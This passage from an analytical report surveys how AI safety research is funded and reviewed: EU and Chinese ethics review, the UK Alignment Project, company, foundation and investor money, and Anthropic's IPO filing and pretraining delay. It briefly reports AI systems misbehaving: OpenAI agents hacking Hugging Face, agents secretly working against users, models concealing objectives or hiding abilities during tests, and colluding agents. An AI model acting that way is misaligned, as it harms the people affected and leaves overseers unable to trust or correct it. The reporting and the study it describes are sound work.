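| Whose research | Projects that seek EU money | Risky AI research by any institution or company in the country |
| Harms given most prominence | Violations of rights, discrimination, damage to democracy, jobs and the environment | Threats to dignity, public order, health, the environment and sustainable development |
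| Urgent work | No separate emergency track | Review within 72 hours |

European ethics experts do not work for the applicant, so they have no obvious reason to approve a project without proper scrutiny. Most members of a Chinese committee may be colleagues of the researchers they review, and their employer may strongly want the project to proceed. The second review corrects for this, but only for listed projects. However, China's rules also cover privately funded laboratories, which the Commission's experts do not review.

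Reviewers in the European Union and China look for many of the same problems, including bias, invasions of privacy and machines that people cannot overrule. They differ most on politics. For example, a team might build an AI system that helps residents organise a campaign against a polluting factory. The Commission's guide says that AI should "maintain and foster democratic processes", so European reviewers might count the campaign as a benefit. In China, the system's ability to mobilise people could be enough to send it to government-appointed experts, who could still approve it.

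China's rules provide more explicitly for emergencies. If a team wanted to adapt its ambulance model within days of an earthquake, the committee would normally have to finish an emergency review in 72 hours. For a listed system, the 2026 measures give the committee 36 hours before the case goes to the government's experts. The 2023 rules forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards, although a committee with 36 hours will check less than one with a month. The fast track is only for public emergencies, so a company racing a competitor has to follow the ordinary timetable.

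In the EU, applicants can speed up ethics review mainly by preparing well. The ERC's *Ethics guidance* advises that a good self-assessment shortens the process, and most projects never need a full assessment. A European team that had to start within days would probably need other funding anyway, because a normal Horizon Europe grant takes months to arrange even when there are no ethical concerns.

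## Funds reserved for AI safety research

A reserved fund leaves existing project plans as they are, whereas European and Chinese ethics reviewers change their terms. The ambulance team could ignore a fund for research on dispatch failures and keep its existing grant, deadlines and paperwork. Such a fund has little effect on speed-focused projects unless it draws away their researchers. But the ambulance team could also ignore the findings of the research on failures.

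### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for ways to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and for ways to design systems that do not try. Universities, nonprofit organisations and companies in Britain and abroad could apply.

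The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. The UK government announced the grants on February 20, 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which reports that the recipients come from eight countries.

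The institute rejected some 740 proposals but has not said how many of them its reviewers thought worth funding. Some may have been weak, since it had encouraged people who were only beginning to explore the subject to apply.

Reviewers judged a short expression of interest on whether the project was relevant to alignment, feasible, innovative and actionable (meaning that it would produce something other people could use), and whether the team could deliver it with the money requested. None of these criteria covered harm that the research itself might do. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with an expert assigned by the institute, and a separate panel assessed the result. This coaching was meant to produce a stronger plan and a sounder budget, whereas Stanford's ethics panel coaches applicants to make their research less harmful.

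The institute normally pays each month in arrears, and only after the team has reported on its milestones. At the end of the project, it checks whether the team delivered everything it had agreed to.

The 60 projects draw on fields from mathematics to cognitive science. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, and whether deliberately making a system forget things could help.

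### A second round that did not open

In February 2026 the British government said it was making £27 million available through the fund, and the AI Security Institute promised to take new applications that summer. The institute's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. But a later notice on the fund's main page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

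The notice gives no reason. The money may have run out, because according to the same page the institute "awarded" over £27 million in the first round. If that figure is right, the average grant was about £450,000. The 60 awards are good evidence that the British government and its partners have paid for safety research, but researchers who planned their year around a second round had only an announcement to rely on.

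The institute has also funded research on a smaller scale. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in places such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. A separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant. This condition is sensible because a reserved fund adds nothing if it pays for work that would happen anyway.

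Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), helps fund the Alignment Project and has programmes of its own. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to obtain mathematical guarantees about AI systems that control things like power grids. The original design required an AI to supply a proof that its plan met the safety rules before anyone carried the plan out.

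### Company money and independence

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about 21% of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers, so companies that build AI systems are partly funding some of the researchers who study how those systems might go wrong.

There is a good case for taking company money. It makes the fund larger, and Amazon supplies computing time that few university laboratories could afford. Companies that profit from AI arguably ought to pay for research into its dangers. Having a mix of funders also offers some protection, because a project that one company dislikes may still appeal to a government or a foundation.

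Under the AI Security Institute's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and final decisions are based on these reviews. A company among the funders could therefore give a low score to a study likely to embarrass it. There is no evidence that any company did so, but outsiders cannot rule it out unless the funders publish their criteria and scores.

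The field is also small enough for people to have several roles. Bengio founded LawZero and is one of the fund's expert advisers, and another adviser is a visiting scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute says advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but does not describe them as choosing who receives funding.

Companies have more control over the AI Safety Fund, a pool of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with several philanthropic donors. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, published by the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, described the fund's manager, the Meridian Institute, as an "independent administrator". The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists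 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors that detect AI agents secretly working against their users. The forum did not cause the change of manager, but researchers who test the companies' products now depend on an organisation that those companies founded.

Funders have the tightest control when a single company gives the grant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training AI models further. The company publishes the weights of its own models, so anybody can download and alter them, and it wants outside help making this safer. It encourages grantees to publish, but its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) requires them to get written approval before publishing anything that uses the company's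 materials or mentions the company. Because the grant consists of credits for the company's own service, this requirement probably covers most of the research it supports.

The terms let the company refuse permission to publish for any reason. They also give it a permanent right to use the results in its products, though it does not own the results. A university would be wise to negotiate a separate agreement, which can override these terms. Requiring the company's approval could do more damage than bias in choosing projects, because researchers can take a rejected project to another funder, but a result the company blocks may never be published.

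### Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant

Foundations do not sell AI models, so they can more easily pay for research that AI companies would dislike. The largest foundation funding AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It also co-funded NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* confirms the sum and calls it the foundation's largest AI safety grant. The commitment is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

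Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, wants to use AI systems to speed up alignment research. It plans to combine mathematical theory with small and medium-sized experiments, without large training runs. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million, almost a third, depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". This award condition concerns Resolution's growth. It protects Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers Resolution turns out not to need, but does not require Resolution to show that any AI system has become safer.

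That may be unavoidable. Nobody can promise a breakthrough in alignment by a certain date, and Resolution says it would also count as a useful result finding out why alignment is hard. A funder that paid only for positive findings would encourage researchers to exaggerate.

Coefficient Giving's other large grants this year include one to Redwood Research, for which its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years. Redwood is a technical laboratory whose chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. If OpenAI had been paying for that investigation, it would have had reason to limit it.

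Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* also calls for people to found new organisations. The foundation thinks that many staff at the leading AI companies could do more good by leaving to start their own projects. If enough of them left, a reserved fund would slow capabilities research by taking away some of the people who do it.

### Two coalitions with different ideas of harm

On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, announced a funding call worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one AI model at a time, although millions of agents built by different organisations will soon be negotiating and trading with one another. Two agents that are safe on their own might still collude, or set off a rush of transactions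 that neither would have started alone. The funders want realistic test environments, a better understanding of how groups of agents behave, stronger identity and reputation systems, and ways to oversee whole populations of agents.

Google expects to profit from agents, so this call also raises the question of independence, but its conditions are friendlier to researchers than those of Thinking Machines. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, companies may take part but cannot lead a project, and Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, does not normally seek ownership of the results. Reviewers also ask why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. The call closed on August 8, and the funders expected to name the winners in the autumn.

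Humanity AI, a much larger coalition, has broader aims. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes a five-year initiative by ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla. Their interests include democracy, labour, education and the arts. Research on making AI systems controllable is at most a small part of the initiative, so counting the $500 million as money for safety research would be misleading.

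Most of the Humanity AI coalition's pledge has yet to be spent. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the coalition announced its first grants in May 2026. Twelve organisations received $500,000 each, apparently without an open competition, and the research institute Data & Society received $3 million. These grants total $9 million, less than 2% of the pledge. Another $10 million is set aside for a later call.

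The two coalitions would judge the same proposal differently. Suppose a researcher proposes to study whether dispatch software sends ambulances more slowly to poor districts. Humanity AI's foundations might well be interested, but the study would be ineligible for the multi-agent call because it concerns a single system. Schmidt Sciences' main safety programme, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, would most likely reject it too. That programme excludes research on fairness and bias unless it bears on the programme's own questions, which are mostly about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Bias was the most common risk in Stanford's ethics reviews, but much of the money reserved for safety cannot be spent on it.

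### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

One Alignment Project grant shows how hard it can be to separate safety research from research that makes AI models stronger. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust an AI model during training. They are testing one whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what a model will learn and steer it away from bad behaviour. They will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would interest companies that want stronger models.

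The multi-agent call has the clearest rule against such spillover. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable "in the absence of a clear safety motivation". It also excludes projects whose main contribution is a better-performing system, with the safety analysis secondary or added afterwards, "regardless of framing", so relabelling such a project as safety research does not make it eligible.

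Suppose several towns each have an AI agent that bargains with the others over spare ambulances. A proposal to find out when their bargains leave a district with no ambulance would pass the test, but a proposal to make the agents reach agreement faster would fail, even if it were titled "Safe Emergency Coordination". If the researchers found a way to prevent districts from being left without ambulances, more towns might trust the agents and give them more power. The rule does not exclude research with such side effects, and could hardly do so without excluding most useful safety research.

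Schmidt Sciences asks applicants for a plausible argument that their project will "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones. Its list of exclusions covers product engineering, and general capability tests with no clear link to safety, but contains no general rule about safety research that also advances AI capabilities. Its research agenda includes that problem as a subject for study, with questions such as whether giving AI systems a richer picture of the world would make them more reliable or mainly better at getting around constraints.

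An AI system that finds weaknesses in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Thinking Machines proposes training a model in mainly defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, and then measuring how much it has improved at both defence and attack. The company warns that an apparent advantage for defenders may disappear when determined attackers work on the model, or may exist only because the model hid its abilities during the test. This method would let reviewers measure dual use instead of guessing, but only after someone has trained the model.

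These rules reflect a disagreement about how much spillover matters. A lenient funder can argue that the big companies would soon have found any improvement themselves, so a small grant changes little. A stricter funder can reply that safety research has to catch up with capabilities research, and that advancing both equally doesn't help it do so. The lenient argument is more convincing for a minor efficiency improvement than for a new training method that the companies have overlooked.

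The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, wants science and safety "to accelerate in tandem with AI". Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program offers grants, usually of $30,000 to $100,000, plus computing power and desks in San Francisco or Berlin. The program considers proposals for insurance against AI accidents, but also for automated nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation.

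Foresight judges projects partly on whether they reduce existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and whether they can achieve something in one to three years, before AI reaches human level. It prefers projects that use AI as their main tool, because a small team can then do work that used to require a large one. An applicant in nanotechnology might find these criteria hard to reconcile, since automating a powerful new technology could create risks as well as reduce them.

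### How fast the funders decide

Several safety funders have sped up their decisions, and some decide much faster than a government science agency. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which offered about $40 million for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy promised to answer a 300-word outline within two weeks and to make a decision roughly two months after receiving the full proposal. A year later, the foundation, by then renamed, approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman just 12 days after their first conversation, to set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Thinking Machines Lab promises to review proposals for its *Safety Research Grants* within a week of the deadline.

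| Funder | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | One week after the deadline for review (promised) |
| Coefficient Giving, mathematicians' institute | 12 days after the first conversation (actual) |
| Resolution's grant from Coefficient Giving | Six weeks after the first conversation (actual) |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Eight to ten weeks after the deadline (promised) |
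| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | Eight to ten weeks after the first application (promised) |
| Foresight Institute | About three months after the deadline (promised) |

NSF's six-month target is longer than any of these, but NSF handles far more proposals. Funders may also miss their targets. The Alignment Project was due to inform applicants by November 19, 2025, but the British government did not announce the winners until February, though the institute may have told them earlier.

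Coefficient Giving became faster partly by removing checks. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation argues that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that new organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. If that is right, safety research also depends on speed, because a method for controlling powerful AI is of little use if it comes after the AI. But fewer people now have a chance to spot a weak plan, which is a considerable risk for a grant as large as Resolution's. These grants are too recent for anyone to compare their results with those of slower ones.

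### A few donors

Much of this money comes from a married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list compiled in 2026 for people who seek or give money in the field, estimates what each of the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% to 75% of the total, depending on whether one uses the list's figure for it or the foundation's own. The estimates are rough and may count some money twice, but Coefficient Giving would still rank first after any plausible correction.

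Some of these programmes share donors. Schmidt Sciences, financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs its own programme and also supports the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and the multi-agent call. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and has put money into two others. A researcher with an unpopular idea may find that the same few donors support most of the programmes.

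When one donor dominates a field, the whole field can easily neglect what that donor overlooks. Open Philanthropy admitted in its 2025 call that its 21 preferred research areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". People hoping for a grant also have a reason not to criticise the funder. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a proposal for a public database of funding opportunities, says that the big funders are best suited to large grants and people they already know, and that an outsider cannot tell whether a small project is fully funded or will close without another $30,000.

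Defenders of the big funders can point to Resolution, since a committee of cautious donors would probably not have given $160 million to a month-old organisation in six weeks. Coefficient Giving says that its main constraint is staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also expects to keep refusing good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones, which is a reason to have other funders.

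EA Funds is starting a fund that takes applications from anyone at any time, because it expects this to turn up projects nobody would have thought to ask for. It adds that large grants to established organisations depend on someone having made the first small ones. Manifund, an online platform, lets multiple people make grants independently. Resolution will give a little of its own money to other researchers and hopes to find more donors later. A database helps applicants find funders, but the field needs new donors to become less dependent on a single donor.

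By the bulletin's estimates, new donors will reduce Coefficient Giving's share to a little over half in 2026, even though its spending will more than double. One of the largest newcomers is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and may give $250 million to AI safety this year. Resolution expects Anthropic's stock market listing to release much more. The field may therefore depend less on one couple and more on people and institutions whose wealth rises with the value of AI companies.

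## What private investors ask about safety

A foundation whose wealth comes from AI shares can give some of it to safety research, but until it sells those shares, it also profits from whatever makes AI companies more valuable. Every equity investor in AI also profits this way, and most have no charitable purpose to balance that interest.

An investor gains when a company earns revenue early, and suffers only part of the harm when its product fails. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has built the ambulance model and is ready to sell it. Six more months of testing would cost $2 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a disastrous failure from 2% to 1%. Such a failure would bankrupt the company and do $500 million of harm to the public. The testing is worth $5 million to the public (1% of $500 million) but only $500,000 to the shareholders (1% of $50 million), who cannot lose more than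 their shares are worth. They would do better to skip it. A foundation that had paid for the model with a grant would give up no sales by waiting, and could count the harm to callers in full. (This leaves out the callers whom an earlier launch would have helped.)

Customers and regulators can give a company a financial reason to test its models. If cities refuse to buy an untested model, the company has to test it to make sales. A regulator can have the same effect by banning sales of systems that do not meet its rules, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI. Reputation matters most to a company with many customers to lose, since news of one misdirected ambulance could end its talks with forty other cities.

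Liability is less reliable, because a court cannot collect more than the company and its insurers can pay. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

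### The venture capitalists' pledge of 2023

Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of technology investors and executives, tried to make safety a normal part of start-up investing. In November 2023 it published voluntary AI commitments for start-ups and the firms that back them. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, attended the launch, and 35 investors signed the commitments, including General Catalyst, Bain Capital and Lux Capital, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023).

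The venture coalition's five commitments are to win support for responsible AI throughout the company, be open about how it builds its systems, forecast their risks and benefits, audit and test them, and keep improving them. A longer protocol explains how to carry them out. Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture coalition commitments encourage responsible AI development in absence of regulatory guidance* describes it as help for both founders and funders.

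The organisers made a business case as well as an ethical one. Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023) reports their argument that investors and buyers will not want to give money to a start-up that cannot guarantee responsible use. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the group, pointed out that big companies employ teams to work on responsible AI, while early-stage companies have nobody in that role.

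If the signatories acted on that argument, they would turn down companies that fell short on safety. They could also write safety into the terms of their deals. Venture firms sometimes pay in instalments that depend on milestones, so a firm could hold back half its money until an outside auditor had tested the ambulance model on callers with strong accents. The pledge requires neither, and Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing* calls the principles "broad-strokes". No signatory appears to have announced that it turned down a company or changed the terms of a deal because of them, though some may have done either privately, since venture firms rarely explain their refusals.

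Other investors opposed the whole approach. A month before the pledge, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argued that slowing AI causes deaths and listed "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas holding technology back. After the launch, some founders and rival investors complained online that such commitments would burden small companies more than large ones. That worry is harder to apply to five general promises that nobody enforces than to a long compliance process, which might require a five-person start-up to take an engineer off the product.

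Investors who want to ask about safety now have better tools. Project Liberty's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* describes consultations at a Stanford summit whose participants represented over $4 trillion in capital. That figure does not measure how much capital they would withhold from a careless company.

### Norway's fund and shareholder votes

Very large investors bear more of the public harm than venture firms do. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed companies. If one of these companies profited from releasing a dangerous AI system that damaged many others, the fund could lose more on the damaged companies than it gained on the one that released the system.

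Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, to be able to explain it, and to manage its risks, with people overseeing the systems. These expectations guide the fund's conversations with companies and its votes at their annual meetings. The fund does not make them a condition for buying shares, which would be hard to do because it aims to own small stakes in a very wide range of companies.

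The fund can exclude companies on ethical grounds. In 2022 it excluded Cognyte, an Israeli maker of surveillance software, because of the risk that its products would contribute to human rights abuses, a kind of misuse that Stanford's panellists often raised. But the fund acted under its general human rights rule, before it had published any expectations about AI. When the fund excludes a company, it also sells its existing shares to somebody else, so the company loses no money directly.

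Shareholders who keep their shares can propose resolutions. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The Norwegian fund voted in favour, and the proposal won 37.5% of the vote. Two months earlier, a proposal at Microsoft for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation won about 21%.

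Those figures are high for proposals that management opposed, and a board that ignores a third of its shareholders may regret it. But both proposals failed, they asked only for reports, and most such resolutions do not bind a company even if they pass. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes, so outside investors could not win without the founders' support.

### Venture funds that specialise in safety

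A few small venture firms, such as Juniper Ventures and Mythos Ventures, look for companies that make AI safer. They resemble reserved funds, except that they expect a profit. They refuse most companies because those companies work on something else, and the companies they refuse can go to ordinary venture firms.

These specialists can make a difference by investing early. Goodfire, which builds tools for examining what happens inside AI models, raised about $7 million in 2024 from a group that included both firms. In 2025 it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, in a round led by Menlo Ventures, an ordinary venture firm. But Lightspeed, a mainstream firm, led the 2024 round, so Goodfire might have raised that money without the specialists.

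The need for profit limits what such funds can support. Customers will pay for software that tests chatbots, catches intruders or monitors AI agents. A proof that a certain method of controlling AI cannot work is unlikely to find a buyer, although it could save other researchers years. Like grant-makers, these funds also have to watch for safety relabelling.

### What Anthropic told its investors

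Anthropic says more about safety than most companies that sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects, and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

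A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects most of its directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. An investor who buys ordinary shares therefore cannot force the company to move faster or be more careful. Safety did affect the terms of this investment, but Anthropic set those terms, and investors could only accept them or not invest.

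The trust may offer less protection than it appears to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed Anthropic's S-1 filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company.

About 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including a warning that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also says that the models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.

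Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. This focus is mostly due to securities law, which requires a company to tell investors how they might lose money. The filing therefore treats even the end of humanity as a business risk.

One passage describes how Anthropic lost customers after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns that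 the dispute could deter other customers too.

None of this kept investors away. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Some buyers may have admired the refusal, and others may have thought the lost government business was too small to matter.

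Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, but growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before and the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, with another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. The commitments alone equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these bills only if it grows several times larger, which will make a long pause financially difficult.

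### A six-week delay and a 16% rise

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

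According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

These decisions are about people and computers, so they are better evidence of a shift than the risk warnings. They also went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the share documents that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

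Investors seemed delighted. Anthropic's shares closed 15.86% higher that day, adding $190 billion to the company's value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a report by 정 (2026) on the South Korean site iNews24.

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| November 19, offering price | $83.00 |
| Week of November 23, low point | Below $83 |
| November 27, close (calculated from the next day's rise) | $91.88 |
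| November 30, early trading | $98.85 |
| November 30, close | $106.45 |

Other things happened at the same time. The shares had fallen 6% in premarket trading the day after their debut, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that they had dipped below the offering price the week before the announcement. Some investors were probably looking for a bargain. Technology shares also rose generally on November 30, with Alphabet up 7.4%.

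Reuters reported that Anthropic had also found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and shares in several cybersecurity companies rose by 8% to 12%. An investor who bought Anthropic that day may have been paying for what its models can do. 정 mentions analysts who thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company, but a single day's price is not enough to separate the effect of those measures from that of the technology.

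It is also unclear how long the gain lasted. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that the shares rose 10.98% on Friday, December 4, to close at $91.88, which would mean the whole gain had disappeared within the week. But the shares must have closed at exactly $91.88 the previous Friday, so EconoTimes may have used the wrong week's figures. If so, the shares had already risen 11% on the last trading day before Amodei's announcement.

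The delay probably costs investors little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, points out that Anthropic is not stopping its research in the meantime, and thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research, the group's model predicts that this research would become fully automated a median of about two weeks later.

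Such forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest why shareholders could welcome the pause. It made the company more careful and delayed its progress by only a few days. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Nobody knows how the value of Anthropic's shares would change if it alone adopted that wait.

Amodei believes that competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its example pushes other companies to improve. The political scientist Dave Karpf is unconvinced. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that a race for market share and "investor cash" is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race. Amodei had conceded part of this in September, when he wrote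 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

### Do investors pay for safety or for talent?

Safe Superintelligence, which the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the best example of investors paying for a safety mission. It planned to build only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and promised to shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. That September it had about ten employees and nothing to sell, but raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

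Safe Superintelligence's investors agreed to wait for revenue, so investors do not always demand speed. It is less clear that safety persuaded them. They may have been drawn by Sutskever's record, since he had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had helped start the modern boom in AI, or by the prospect that the first company to build superintelligence would be extremely valuable. One of the investors was Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder had complained about "trust and safety" less than a year earlier.

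Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Like Safe Superintelligence, it raised money before releasing a product, but it had promised AI that people could understand and customise rather than a company devoted to safety. It does offer small grants to outside safety researchers. Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, before it had published any framework for managing the risks of its models. Famous founders could evidently raise billions with or without a safety mission. Safe Superintelligence's higher valuation might include a premium for safety, for Sutskever, or for its more ambitious goal.

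GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. Its statement lists "a focus on safety" among the reasons Anthropic became a market leader, after its links with cloud providers and its useful products. GIC's head of technology investment praised the company's "thoughtful approach" but attributed the investment to the leadership team and its technical depth. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) emphasized growth, reporting that more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years before.

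The evidence suggests that talent and growth explain investors' choices better than safety does. Investors have paid for both in companies that made no special promise about safety, and no large investor is known to have turned down a promising AI company for lacking such a promise. But the two explanations overlap. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. If careful companies attract better researchers, an investor who cares only about talent will also fund some safety, as long as researchers keep choosing employers that way.

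## How much AI research money goes to safety

Charitable funders of AI safety expect to commit about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and safety papers make up a growing share of papers at the main AI conferences. It is unclear whether safety's share of all AI research spending is also growing, because companies do much of that research and don't publish what they spend on safety.

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown, but safety's share of all AI research money may still have fallen. If a country doubled its safety funding from $10 million to $20 million while its total AI research budget grew from $100 million to $400 million, safety's share would fall from 10% to 5%.

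### Charitable funding

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed about as much as in all of 2025.

The estimates for 13 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is mostly a forecast. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 1, and $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, which has since removed the page that gave this target. The totals also count some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Even if the funders fell a third short of the forecast, the total would more than double.

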